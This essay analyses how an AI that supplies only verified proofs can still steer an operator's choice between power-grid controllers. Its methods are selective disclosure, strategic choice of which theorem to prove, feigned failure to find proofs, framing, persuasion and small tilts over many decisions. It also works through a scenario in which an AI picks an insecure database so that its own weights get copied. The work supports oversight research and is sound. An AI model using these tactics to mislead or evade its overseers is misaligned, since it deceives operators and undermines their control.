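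Despite its title, the paper measures only texts and assumes from earlier research that a change in framing affects readers. Some of the changes may be errors by the classifying model, especially in texts close to the line between neutral and negative. The four models were small or old even when the paper came out. For certified results, the most useful finding is that summaries often changed in tone although nobody had asked for that, so an AI with no preference between A and B may still make one of them sound better.

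Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested overclaiming more closely in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, using 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models. They looked for three ways a summary could make a conclusion broader than the original: dropping the numbers and talking about a whole category of people, moving a finding from the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation. For instance, one study had found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for them.

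The researchers tested the newer models on 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion. The table gives the share of summaries that contained a broad conclusion, first after a plain request for a summary and then after a request that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
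| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse, and Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why. Making the output less random did help. Across all the models, newer ones tended to overgeneralise more than older ones.

They also compared several models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. The comparison is demanding because the experts were writing for other experts. A university press office might have drawn broad conclusions even more often than the models.

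Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as too broad if it went further than the original, whether or not it was true, and they didn't test readers. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models. Not all three types of change apply to mathematics, because theorems are already general and in the present tense. But qualifiers can still be dropped, and the theorem about controller A depends on three: "in the engineers' model", "on the list" and "within a minute". An AI that tends to drop qualifiers will overclaim about A even if it has no goal of its own. The operator can't tell for certain from whether an AI overclaims if its intent is good or bad.

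### Ten problems that weren't open

People also overclaim on behalf of an AI. In October 2025, the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published, and Weil deleted the post.

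Finding those papers was useful, but Weil misdescribed what GPT-5 had done. A certificate wouldn't have prevented this mistake. If GPT-5 had written correct Lean proofs for all ten problems, the kernel would have accepted them whether or not somebody else had solved the problems first. Comparing the announcement with the formal statements would have shown that the certificates didn't cover the claim of novelty, but recognizing that the claim was false took someone who knew what "open" meant on the site.

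The same limit applies to controller A. An operator can learn from the formal statement that "95% reliable" is unproven, but needs data about the grid to find out how reliable A is.

### When an AI explains its verdict

Experiments with readers are scarcer. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 1,192 Americans to judge 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read an AI's verdict on it, and could then change their rating. About half the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also read an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model.

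The main results concern headlines, which roughly half the participants rated. A deceptive verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, about 30% of the total change in each case.

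In a system that accepts only certified results, the checker would block the false verdicts and therefore most of this effect. The experiment can't show how much an AI could achieve by explaining a true verdict in a misleading way, because no participant saw such an explanation. It does suggest that an explanation can change beliefs beyond what the verdict alone does. The experiment measured beliefs about headlines, and participants didn't have to act on those beliefs.

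The paper's title refers to another finding, that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison when they registered the study. Honest explanations may have changed ratings less because people's first ratings were already closer to the truth, which left less room for change.

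People did notice some bad arguments. Deceptive explanations that didn't logically support the verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than those that did. Noticing bad logic wouldn't help the grid operator, since an AI explaining a certified result has a valid argument available and can mislead without making a logical error.

The study also illustrates how hard it is to judge explanations by hand. One of its trivia examples labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The mistake may be in the paper and not in the experiment, and it doesn't affect the main results.

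### Do informed readers resist?

The best evidence that some people resist wording effects comes from the Utrecht site. Holleman and colleagues combined users' education and interest in politics into one measure of political sophistication. For pairs such as "allow" and "ban", the wording effect was 0.39 among the least sophisticated users and 0.06 among the most sophisticated. When they analysed education and interest separately, only the result for education was statistically significant. The lack of a significant result for interest fits van de Pol's finding that the headings affected very interested and less interested people alike.

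In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. Some of them may have been overconfident, since they were judging their own knowledge. People who did better on a test of careful thinking weren't clearly harder to deceive either.

Chandramouli and Gernand studied whether reading more about the options reduces the effect of framing. In October 2026, 198 students at Penn State each made four decisions similar to the disease problem. Two of the decisions, about an outbreak and a reserve fund, described what each option would save. The other two, about a storm and a wildfire, described what each option would lose. Before each decision, the students could open up to four of seven cards with information such as cost, timing and side effects.

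| Cards opened | Chose the certain option, "saved" wording | Chose the certain option, "lost" wording | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 69% | 49% | 19 points (8 to 30) |
| 2 or 3 | 66% | 70% | −4 points (−18 to 12) |
| 4 | 67% | 61% | 6 points (−6 to 17) |

The difference was clear only in decisions where students had read little. The study can't establish that information protects people from framing, as its authors acknowledge. The students chose how many cards to open, so those who read more may have been more careful to begin with. Each topic appeared with only one wording, and the "lost" scenarios always came last, when students opened fewer cards. The differences after two or more cards are also uncertain enough that effects of more than 10 points remain possible.

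One card described outcomes as saved and another described them as lost, so a student who opened both had read the problem in both wordings. If reading both wordings was what helped, the remedy would be to show people paired descriptions, which a later section considers, and extra detail might do little. Most of the other details counted against the gamble, which could have pushed students towards the certain option whatever the wording.

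An operator's general education may matter less than their knowledge of the subject. The most sophisticated voters in Utrecht answered questions about familiar issues on which many already had opinions. A highly educated operator reading about an unfamiliar controller has no such opinions, and could be as easy to influence as the least sophisticated voters. No study here tested this, but it would be unsafe to assume that expert users are immune because educated voters were.

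### Asking another AI to read the results

An operator who doubts the explanation could give the certified results to a second AI and ask which controller to install, but the wording may affect that AI's answer too. Chandramouli and Gernand gave six language models the same four scenarios, with versions in the opposite wording, and recorded 11,519 choices. Without any cards, the models chose the certain option much less often when the wording described losses. The gap was 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least affected model, and 79 points for Llama 4 Maverick.

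Each model was tested with three limits on how many cards it could open. The gap was smaller than without cards in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and limit, but it was small enough to count as negligible by the researchers' 10-point standard in only two. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, which had a gap of 60 points with no cards and 66 points with four. As with the students, some of the improvement may have come from cards that favoured the certain option.

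In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to favour the option a model had originally rejected, while trying to keep the facts the same. The models changed their decisions in 28.6% of cases. Drawing attention to different values had the largest effect, while making descriptions more vivid had little effect. Many of these changes reflected the models' general sensitivity to wording, since paraphrases with no intended slant also changed between 11% and 23% of decisions, depending on the model and the part of the text. Some rewrites also weren't equivalent to the originals. For example, one changed "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", which leaves out the harm.

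The main results in *Framing Matters* come from small models, and Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answered directly. They cite another study from 2026 in which reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave no sign of being affected by whether a risky choice was described in terms of gains or losses. A second AI of that kind might treat "570 passed" and "30 failed" as the same fact. But if the first AI reported only the power station tests, the second would still need the formal statement to discover that A had failed the others.

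## How far selected true results can move a careful decision maker

So far, the operator has taken certified answers at face value. A more careful operator knows that the AI may have aims of its own and expects *selective disclosure*, which means reporting only some of the true results one has or could obtain. Suppose the AI reports only that controller A recovered from every power station failure. The careful operator can reason that if the AI is trying to get A installed, and A had also coped with the power line failures, the AI would probably have mentioned it. Under the right conditions, this suspicion is enough to protect the operator.

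### Reading silence as bad news

The economists Grossman and Milgrom each argued in 1981 that a suspicious buyer can learn everything a seller knows about a product if the seller can withhold information but can't lie. Their argument also applies to certificates. Suppose the AI knows how many of the twelve desirable properties A has and can certify the exact number in a single theorem. It wants the operator to think as highly of A as possible. The operator knows this, and considers every number from 0 to 12 equally likely.

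If the AI never reported the number, the operator would expect six properties, the average. An AI whose controller has seven or more would then do better to prove it. Silence would therefore mean six or fewer, and the operator would expect three. The AI would then do better to report four, five or six as well, so silence would mean three or fewer and the operator would expect 1.5. By the same reasoning, the AI would report two and three, and then one. In the end, the AI stays silent only when the controller has none of the properties, and the operator knows this. Economists call this unravelling, and it happens without any rule that forces the AI to report.

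The argument depends on more than a sound checker. The operator has to know what the AI could have reported and that it has the result. They also have to know which way the AI is pushing, because an AI that secretly wanted A rejected would keep quiet about A's good points. The AI must be able to report everything easily. Finally, the operator has to assume that anything the AI leaves out is as bad as possible for the decision it wants.

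The case of the grid operator with time for only three properties doesn't meet one of these conditions, because the AI has to leave out nine results whatever they show. Suspicion still helps the operator a little. Suppose the operator knows that the AI favours A and will show the largest margin for A that it can. Before seeing any results, the operator thinks each of the twelve properties is equally likely to belong to A alone, to B alone or to both. The table gives the chances that each controller has more of the twelve properties.

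| What the operator sees | A is better | Tie | B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| A wins 3–0 on properties drawn at random | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| A wins 3–0 on properties the AI chose | 52% | 16% | 31% |
| A wins 3–1 on properties the AI chose | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| A wins 3–2 on properties the AI chose | Below 1% | 1% | 99% |

A narrow win for A is strong evidence against A, because it means the AI couldn't find three properties that only A has. A three-nil win is much weaker evidence for A than it would be if the properties had been chosen at random. But it still makes A more likely to be the better controller, so a careful operator who has to choose will install A. The AI can produce that score whenever A has at least three properties that B lacks, which on these assumptions happens 82% of the time. Without any results, the operator would have tossed a coin. In the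 original example, where the controllers are evenly matched, the AI gets the controller it favors installed whether the operator is careful or trusting.

This operator at least knows that there are twelve properties. Operators can treat a missing result as bad news only if they have thought of the question. If nobody has told them that some controllers are easier to sabotage by radio than others, they won't notice that the AI has proved nothing about that risk.

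### When the AI has an excuse

Dye pointed out in 1985 that silence is much weaker evidence when the person keeping quiet may have nothing to report. He was writing about company managers, but the point applies even more strongly to an AI that searches for proofs. A true statement may have no proof, or only one too long for the AI to find, so an honest AI will often have nothing to report.

Suppose the AI in the example with the exact number sometimes fails to find any proof, whatever the number is. The operator knows how often this happens but can't tell when it has happened. The AI can then hide a bad result by claiming that it failed to find a proof. The table shows the outcome when both sides reason this through.

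| Chance that the AI finds no proof | Numbers the AI hides when it has a proof | Properties the operator expects after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 to 2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 to 4 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 0 to 5 | 5.8 |

If the search fails only one time in ten, a controller with none of the twelve properties can appear to have two or three. The excuse of a failed search also harms honest AIs, because when one really has failed to find a proof about a controller with all twelve, the operator will still expect 2.6 properties and may reject an excellent controller.

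The operator is unlikely to know how often the AI fails to find a proof, and the AI has a reason to make that rate look high. It could withhold proofs on matters unrelated to its goals, so that withholding one on an important matter looks like an ordinary failure. Anyone trying to interpret a missing proof needs to know how often the model really fails. Willison noticed that OpenAI left this figure out when it announced its ten results.

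An AI could also report every result it obtains, good or bad, and still influence the decision by choosing what to look for.

### Choosing the theorem

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor investigating a defendant. He chooses which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full outcome to the judge. Although the judge knows that he wants a conviction, he can get her to convict far more often than she would if she knew all the facts.

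The same numbers apply to theorems. Suppose 30% of the controller designs that reach the operator are sound. The operator approves a design only if it has at least a 50% chance of being sound, so without further information they reject every one. To get designs approved, the AI proposes to settle whether each one has a property shared by all sound designs and three sevenths of unsound ones.

In a batch of ten typical designs, three are sound and seven are not. All three sound designs have the property, and so do three of the unsound ones. The AI certifies these six as having the property and the other four as lacking it. Half of the six are sound, so the operator's belief that each one is sound rises from 30% to exactly 50%, and the operator approves all six. The approval rate rises from zero to 60%, even though the AI made no false statements and the operator knew the AI's goal from the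 start.

The operator gains nothing from this on average. If they had rejected every design, they would have been right about seven out of ten. Now they correctly approve three sound designs and correctly reject four unsound ones, so they are still right about seven. Their three mistakes are now approvals of unsound designs instead of rejections of sound ones.

The AI chose the property with care, as a comparison with other properties shows. Each of these is true of all sound designs.

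| Share of unsound designs with the property | Belief when the AI confirms it | Designs approved | Operator is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 1/7 | 75% | 40% | 90% |
| 2/7 | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| **3/7** | **50%** | **60%** | **70%** |
| 4/7 | 43% | 0% | 70% |

The best theorem for the AI is the weakest one that still persuades the operator. (At exactly 50% the operator has no reason to prefer approval. In the model they approve anyway, but a slightly stronger theorem would give them a reason and leave the AI almost as well off.) An auditor might even like the AI's choice, because it is a test that every sound design passes.

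Probability theory puts only one limit on what the AI can do. The operator's possible beliefs after the test, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the belief they started with. Here the operator ends with a belief of 50% for 60% of designs and zero for the other 40%, which averages 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of beliefs with the right average, some test produces it. The averaging requirement also means that if the operator starts with a belief *p* and approves only at a higher belief *t* or above, the approval rate can't exceed *p*/*t*.

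This gives strict operators considerable protection. An operator who thinks that approving an unsound design is nine times as bad as rejecting a sound one will approve a design only when at least 90% sure it is sound. The AI can then get at most a third of the designs approved, slightly more than the 30% that are sound. The operator still gains nothing on average from the theorem the AI prefers, but the AI gains much less than it would with a more lenient operator.

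The AI's influence also depends on the operator having to make a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the operator could instead give a controller one of the ten grid regions for every ten percentage points of belief that it is sound. At 30% belief, the controller would get three regions. After the AI's test, it would get five regions 60% of the time and none 40% of the time, which still averages three. More generally, if the operator's response rises in a straight line with belief, an AI that wants as many regions as possible can't gain on average from any choice of theorem. Many real decisions, such as whether to install a dam, don't allow this kind of graded response.

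An AI whose aims are closer to the operator's won't necessarily choose more informative theorems. Kamenica and Gentzkow find, in contrast to earlier work on strategic communication, that bringing the sender's and receiver's preferences closer can reduce how much the sender communicates.

### What the AI has to commit to

The judge in the model knows which investigation the prosecutor chose, and Kamenica and Gentzkow call it a key assumption that the prosecutor can't distort or conceal the outcome after he learns it. A checker stops the AI from distorting results, but the AI could still test many properties in private and mention only one.

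Suppose all sound designs have five properties, and each unsound design has a three-sevenths chance of having each one, independently of the rest. An AI that checks a design before naming a property can find one that the design has for 94% of unsound designs. An operator who believes the AI picked the property in advance will approve 96% of all designs, most of them unsound. An operator who knows what the AI is doing will put the chance that a design with the named property is sound at 31%, and will reject every design.

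Without commitment, then, the AI does better against a trusting operator and worse against a careful one. The obvious remedy is to require the AI to name its theorem before it looks at the result, and to report the result either way. This protects the trusting operator, but it also gives the AI the commitment it needs to get a careful operator to approve 60% of designs. The rule is still worth having, because a careful operator who knows the true prior can't do worse on average with the result than without it. It doesn't require the AI to choose an informative theorem, though.

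Frechette (2017), in slides about an experiment on communication, classifies theories of this kind by whether the receiver can verify messages and whether the sender commits to a strategy. Grossman and Milgrom's sellers send verifiable messages without commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has full commitment, which takes the place of verification. The experiment tests cases between these two extremes. Senders choose a strategy, learn the facts and may then revise the strategy, but with a fixed probability the computer uses the original one anyway. An AI that supplies certificates sends verifiable messages, and its degree of commitment depends on the rules that people set for it.

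The model also needs the two sides to agree on the possible states of the world and on how likely each one is. In *bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an economist new to AI alignment connects the model with worries about persuasive AI. The discussion includes the objection that defining the set of possible states will be practically impossible in most cases. Even with only two states, "sound" and "unsound", it is difficult to define "sound". The starting figure of 30% also needs a source, and if that source is the operator's general impression of the designs, the AI may be able to influence the figure.

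### Adding framing to the choice of theorem

*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to the theory. In its model, the sender chooses a framing, such as an advertising slogan, before learning the facts. The framing therefore carries no information about the particular case, but it changes the receiver's starting belief. The receiver then updates that belief on the result of the sender's test, following the ordinary rules of probability.

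Suppose the AI opens its report with a reassuring account of the engineers' long experience, which raises the operator's starting belief that a design is sound from 30% to 40%, although the true share is still 30%. The account alone doesn't change any decision, because 40% is too low for approval. But the AI can now use a weaker theorem, which proves a property that all sound designs and two thirds of unsound designs have. The operator calculates that a design with this property has exactly a 50% chance of being sound and approves it, but the true chance is 39%. The operator approves 77% of designs and decides correctly on only 53% of all designs, whereas rejecting every design would be correct 70% of the time.

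Combining the two methods causes harm that neither caused alone. When the AI could only choose the theorem, a careful operator was never worse off on average than with no AI. That guarantee no longer holds when the operator starts from the wrong belief, even if they reason perfectly from there.

If the test is fixed, a tiny change in the starting belief can change the decision. Dütting and colleagues show this with a version of the prosecutor story. Suppose the evidence points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for half of the innocent ones. After seeing such evidence, a judge who starts with a 33% belief in guilt ends just short of 50% and acquits. A judge who starts at one third ends at exactly 50% and convicts, so the conviction rate jumps from zero to about 66%. (The printed example swaps the guilty and the innocent, but its figures are correct only as described here.) The paper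 proves that such jumps are the normal case unless every message rules out at least one possibility.

When the sender can adjust the test as well as the framing, its success changes smoothly with the starting belief. In the example with controller designs, moving the starting belief from 30% to 31% raises the highest possible approval rate from 60% to a little over 61%. This makes the AI's task easier, because a small error in predicting how the operator will react lowers its success only slightly. The AI can also leave a margin for such errors by choosing a slightly stronger theorem.

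The paper also shows that finding the best framing for a fixed test is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists expect no efficient method to work in every case. This is only slightly reassuring, because the difficulty comes from problems with many possible states and actions, and an operator who has to approve or reject a design faces only two of each.

None of this shows that an AI can raise a real operator's starting belief by ten points. The paper uses language models to estimate how readers would respond to an advertisement's wording, and describes its checks on those estimates as preliminary. The studies of equivalent framing in the previous section measured people's choices, not their beliefs about how likely something was, so they don't establish the ten-point figure either.

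### Do people discount silence?

The careful operator in these models draws every inference that the evidence supports, but real people appear to draw fewer. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument in a simple game. One player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another player, who then acted. Informed players revealed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many of the other players weren't sceptical enough when information was withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

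The players who withheld information also had accurate beliefs, on average, about how others would react, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those beliefs. Leniency and silence therefore reinforce each other. If the operator in the earlier example takes silence to mean three properties when the strict answer is zero, an AI that always has a proof will stay silent about controllers with none, one or two. These have one property on average, so the operator overrates them by an average of two.

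The game is closer to a control room than most laboratory experiments are, because it involves true information that someone may withhold. A real operator would probably find the inference harder. They often can't tell whether the AI has a proof, and they rarely get the feedback that seems to teach people to be sceptical. Large grid failures are uncommon, and even after one, people may not discover which theorem the AI could have reported. But an engineer responsible for a country's electricity has more reason to think hard than someone playing a game. The experiment doesn't show whether the harder inference or the stronger motivation matters more.

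### What happens when an AI argues for one side

The largest experiments on AI persuasion tested whether language models can change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. The researchers told each model which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and a control group had no such conversation.

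The researchers gave the models various strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Offering plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

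The models don't seem to have persuaded people through false claims. An automated fact-checker, whose scores agreed well with professionals' scores, rated 81% of the models' 466,769 claims as more accurate than not. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive settings did tend to be less accurate. For instance, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers found some evidence that the errors were a by-product of making so many claims.

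A filter that blocked every false claim might leave most of this persuasion intact. In the settings that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, a model made about 22 claims in a conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, and moved opinions by 15.9 points. If each blocked claim reduced the effect by 0.3 points, the filter would remove only about two of the 16 points. This is a rough guess, because the 0.3 comes from comparing strategies and nobody removed claims from a finished conversation.

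*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI systems persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 experiments, yet 95.7% of its claims still passed the accuracy threshold. The paper concludes that inaccurate claims weren't the main cause of the persuasion it observed.

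Such numbers are easier to interpret when compared with human performance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved opinions a further 4.6 points. When 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of practice with the same AI, they made 50% more claims per conversation but were not clearly more persuasive.

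The AI did lose its lead when it was held to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims closely predicted persuasion across human and AI conditions. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, which suggests that people responded to the amount of apparent information and not to its truth. People also had little idea who was misleading them, because the share of false claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied.

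The effect extended to small sums of real money. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or a professional canvasser. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These trials don't measure influence outside the certificate. No checker had accepted any of the claims, and a rating of "accurate" from an automated fact-checker is a far weaker guarantee than a proof. Few claims about immigration or taxes could be formally proved. The participants were also giving opinions or spending pennies. Some of the change in opinion may have been justified, since people who hear good evidence ought to change their minds, and the experiments can't separate that part from the rest.

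But the trials do provide some evidence of how people respond to one-sided arguments. A model that can produce 37 claims for whichever side it is told to argue resembles the AI that can show three to nil for either controller. A careful reader would give the number of claims little weight unless they knew how many the model could have produced for the other side. Yet that number was the best predictor of how far people moved.

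Participants may have lacked a reason to be careful. In the 2026 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether they were talking with a human or an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces its effect. Because the study's chatbot was mostly accurate, this is fairly direct evidence that suspicion helps against selected true claims, but it doesn't show that suspicion helps enough. Like the operator with three certificates, a warned reader knows that the AI selected what it presented but not what it left out.

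When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. This decay is reassuring for voters, who may hear from many other people before an election. It is less reassuring for an operator who approves a controller the same afternoon they read the report, because the controller will still be running after the report's influence has faded.

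## Measuring the influence that lies outside the certificate

There are two ways to measure how much influence a certificate leaves to the AI. One counts the different things the AI could have proposed or written, and the other compares people's decisions with and without the AI.

### Counting the choices in bits

A bit is a choice between two possibilities, so an AI that can pick any one of *n* messages controls log₂ *n* bits. Choosing three properties from twelve gives the grid operator's AI 220 possibilities, or 7.8 bits. If it also decides the order of the three, the number of possibilities is six times as large, which adds 2.6 bits. If it writes a 500-word page of explanation and could replace one word in five with an equally good synonym, the choice of synonyms alone gives it 100 bits.

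An AI can also influence decisions by choosing whether to answer. In a comment on the LessWrong post *how to safely use an optimizer*, a user called Lucius pointed out that this choice gives the AI control of one bit per query. He thought a kilobyte of such bits, about 8,000 queries, might be enough to conquer the world.

The post itself proposes that people accept an answer only if it falls within a randomly drawn fraction of all possible answers, which would leave an untrustworthy AI few to choose from. This works only if dangerous answers are extremely rare among those that solve the problem, which another commenter, Gwern, doubted. In his example, an AI planning a project to cure cancer has to choose between two respectable database programs, one of which people often install without setting a proper password. The AI picks that one, and outsiders soon make a copy of the AI.

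A reader objected that this choice was worth much more than one bit. An AI with one bit can choose between two complete plans, which may both use the same database. An AI that can decide which detail to control has already made a larger choice. The objection is correct, but one bit can still give an AI considerable influence. Suppose a random process draws a few of the 220 sets of properties, and the AI can only pick among the sets drawn.

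| Sets the AI can pick from | Bits | Chance that A is installed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 90% |
| 8 | 3 | 98% |
| 220 | 7.8 | 100% |

A single bit moves the AI almost halfway from even odds to certainty, because more than a third of all sets favour A. If the operator asked "A or B?" and followed the answer, one bit would determine the decision. But a hundred bits used to choose between synonyms may change nothing if the operator has already decided.

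The bit count limits how many outcomes the AI can choose between. Ten bits are too few to encode the hidden design of a hostile AI, which would take many thousands. But the count doesn't measure how much depends on each choice, so a low count doesn't show that the channel is harmless.

### Comparing decisions

The other measure looks at what people decide:

*Influence on A = P(A is chosen when the AI proposes) − P(A is chosen when a neutral proposer does)*

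If the neutral proposer draws at random, A leads in 35% of draws (76 of 220), while an AI that wants A can make it lead every time, an increase of 65 percentage points. After ties are settled by a coin flip, A's chance of being installed rises by 50 points, from 50% to 100%. The 50-point figure is more useful because it measures the effect on the decision itself.

With more than two options, one can measure the AI's influence by adding up the sizes of the changes in probability and halving the total. If three controllers each had a one-third chance of being chosen and the AI changed this to 80%, 10% and 10%, its influence would be 47 percentage points. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) applies the same measure to the probabilities of whole courses of events. It defines an AI adviser's power as the most it could change those probabilities from what they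 would have been if the person had followed their usual habits without it.

### Which proposer is neutral?

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose B alone has nine of the twelve properties, A alone has the other three, and the AI gets A installed by proposing those three.

| Baseline | Chance of A under the baseline | AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Three properties drawn at random | 13% | 87 points |
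| An honest AI that reports the score on all twelve | 0% | 100 points |
| An operator whose own three questions would have favoured A | 100% | 0 points |

Random draws are easy to calculate, but hardly anyone would choose questions that way, and a random draw from a slanted list is still slanted. Comparing the AI with an operator working alone shows what the AI changed, but doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. For example, an honest AI that persuaded the operator in the last row to install B would have an influence of 100 points. This baseline can also become outdated. Oberman acknowledges that his model always compares the person with their original unassisted self, although people get worse at tasks they no longer do.

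Engineers could avoid this problem by running the AI twice, once with instructions to favour A and once with instructions to favour B. In both versions of the grid example, A's chance of being installed would be 100% in one run and 0% in the other. Wherever the neutral point lies, at least one of those runs must be 50 or more percentage points away from it. The comparison shows how much the AI could influence the decision if it had a preference, which is a good guide to the danger but not evidence of what the AI actually prefers.

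The choice of baseline also limits what real experiments can show. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and others read information cards. The AI changed people's beliefs or actions more often than the cards did on three of four measures in both the policy and investment tasks. Because the cards were also one-sided, the experiment shows what a conversation adds to slanted reading, but not how far either moved people from a neutral presentation. In the supplement task, an AI with a goal but no instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had.

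The same study gives a reason to measure decisions rather than suspicious wording. In the policy task, 30.3% of the AI's responses contained tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. Yet the two versions didn't differ significantly in how many people they swayed.

### What an AI needs in order to steer

To steer a decision reliably, an AI needs a preference between the outcomes. Without one, it may still propose questions that happen to favour one side, but they shouldn't consistently favour the same side. An AI can have such a preference without planning to steer the decision. For example, a model that developers train on users' ratings will lean towards whatever users rate highly, even if nobody intended that.

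The AI also has to foresee some of the answers, though knowing one property that only A has is enough to give A about a 75% chance. How well it must know the operator depends on the method. Three properties that only A has will favour A however the operator weighs them, so the AI doesn't need to know the weights. It needs to know much more about the operator when it proposes plans. Suppose the controller runs one region, and the AI thinks the operator's ideal is equally likely to be three, four or five. The operator would accept a proposal of seven regions only if their ideal were four or five, and would otherwise leave the controller with one, so the AI could expect five on average. Proposing five would get it five for certain. An operator who keeps their preferences private may therefore receive a better offer.

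Outside information weakens the AI's influence, though perhaps slowly. Suppose the AI has proposed three properties that only A has, and the operator's engineers test some of the remaining nine at random. If the operator adds all the results together, A still has a 98% chance of being installed after three extra tests and an 81% chance after six. Only testing all nine brings it back to 50%. A rival AI trying to get B installed can tie the score at three each with just three tests, because it looks for what the first AI left out. But neither AI has any reason to mention a third controller that is better than both A and B.

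If the operator can reverse a decision, the AI's influence on it lasts only until somebody reviews the decision with better information. The review doesn't undo what happened in the meantime, and it helps little if the same AI chooses its questions.

### Small tilts over many decisions

Suppose an AI advises on many evenly balanced decisions and raises the chance of the option it prefers from 50% to 52%. In 100 independent decisions, this changes about two outcomes. Nobody would notice, because the number of decisions that go the AI's way typically varies by about five through chance. An auditor would need about 2,500 comparable decisions before the excess reached twice the typical variation, and by then the AI would have changed about 50 outcomes, compared with a typical variation of about 25.

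The effect can be much larger when each decision builds on the last. Suppose a country divides its grid into zones and a controller starts with half of them. At every review, the operator either gives the controller one more zone or takes one away, and the reviews stop when it has all the zones or none. If both outcomes are equally likely at each review, the controller ends up with every zone half the time. The table shows what happens if the AI raises the chance of each expansion to 52%.

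| Zones in the country | Chance that the controller ends up with all of them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 69% |
| 50 | 88% |
| 100 | 98% |

With 100 zones, this takes about 1,200 reviews on average. If the controller had won every zone by then, the AI would have gained about 25 more approvals than an even split would give it. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 17, so the auditor still couldn't be confident that anything was wrong.

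The tilt may also grow with use. In Oberman's model, a person follows the advice some fraction of the time, ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each message, the fraction becomes

*ε (new) = (1 − δ) ε + η (1 − ε)*

where η measures how much the message builds reliance and δ how quickly reliance fades. If an operator follows the AI 10% of the time at first, η is 5% and reliance never fades, the operator will follow it 68% of the time after twenty messages. Messages can build reliance without recommending anything unusual, so checking each recommendation wouldn't reveal the change.

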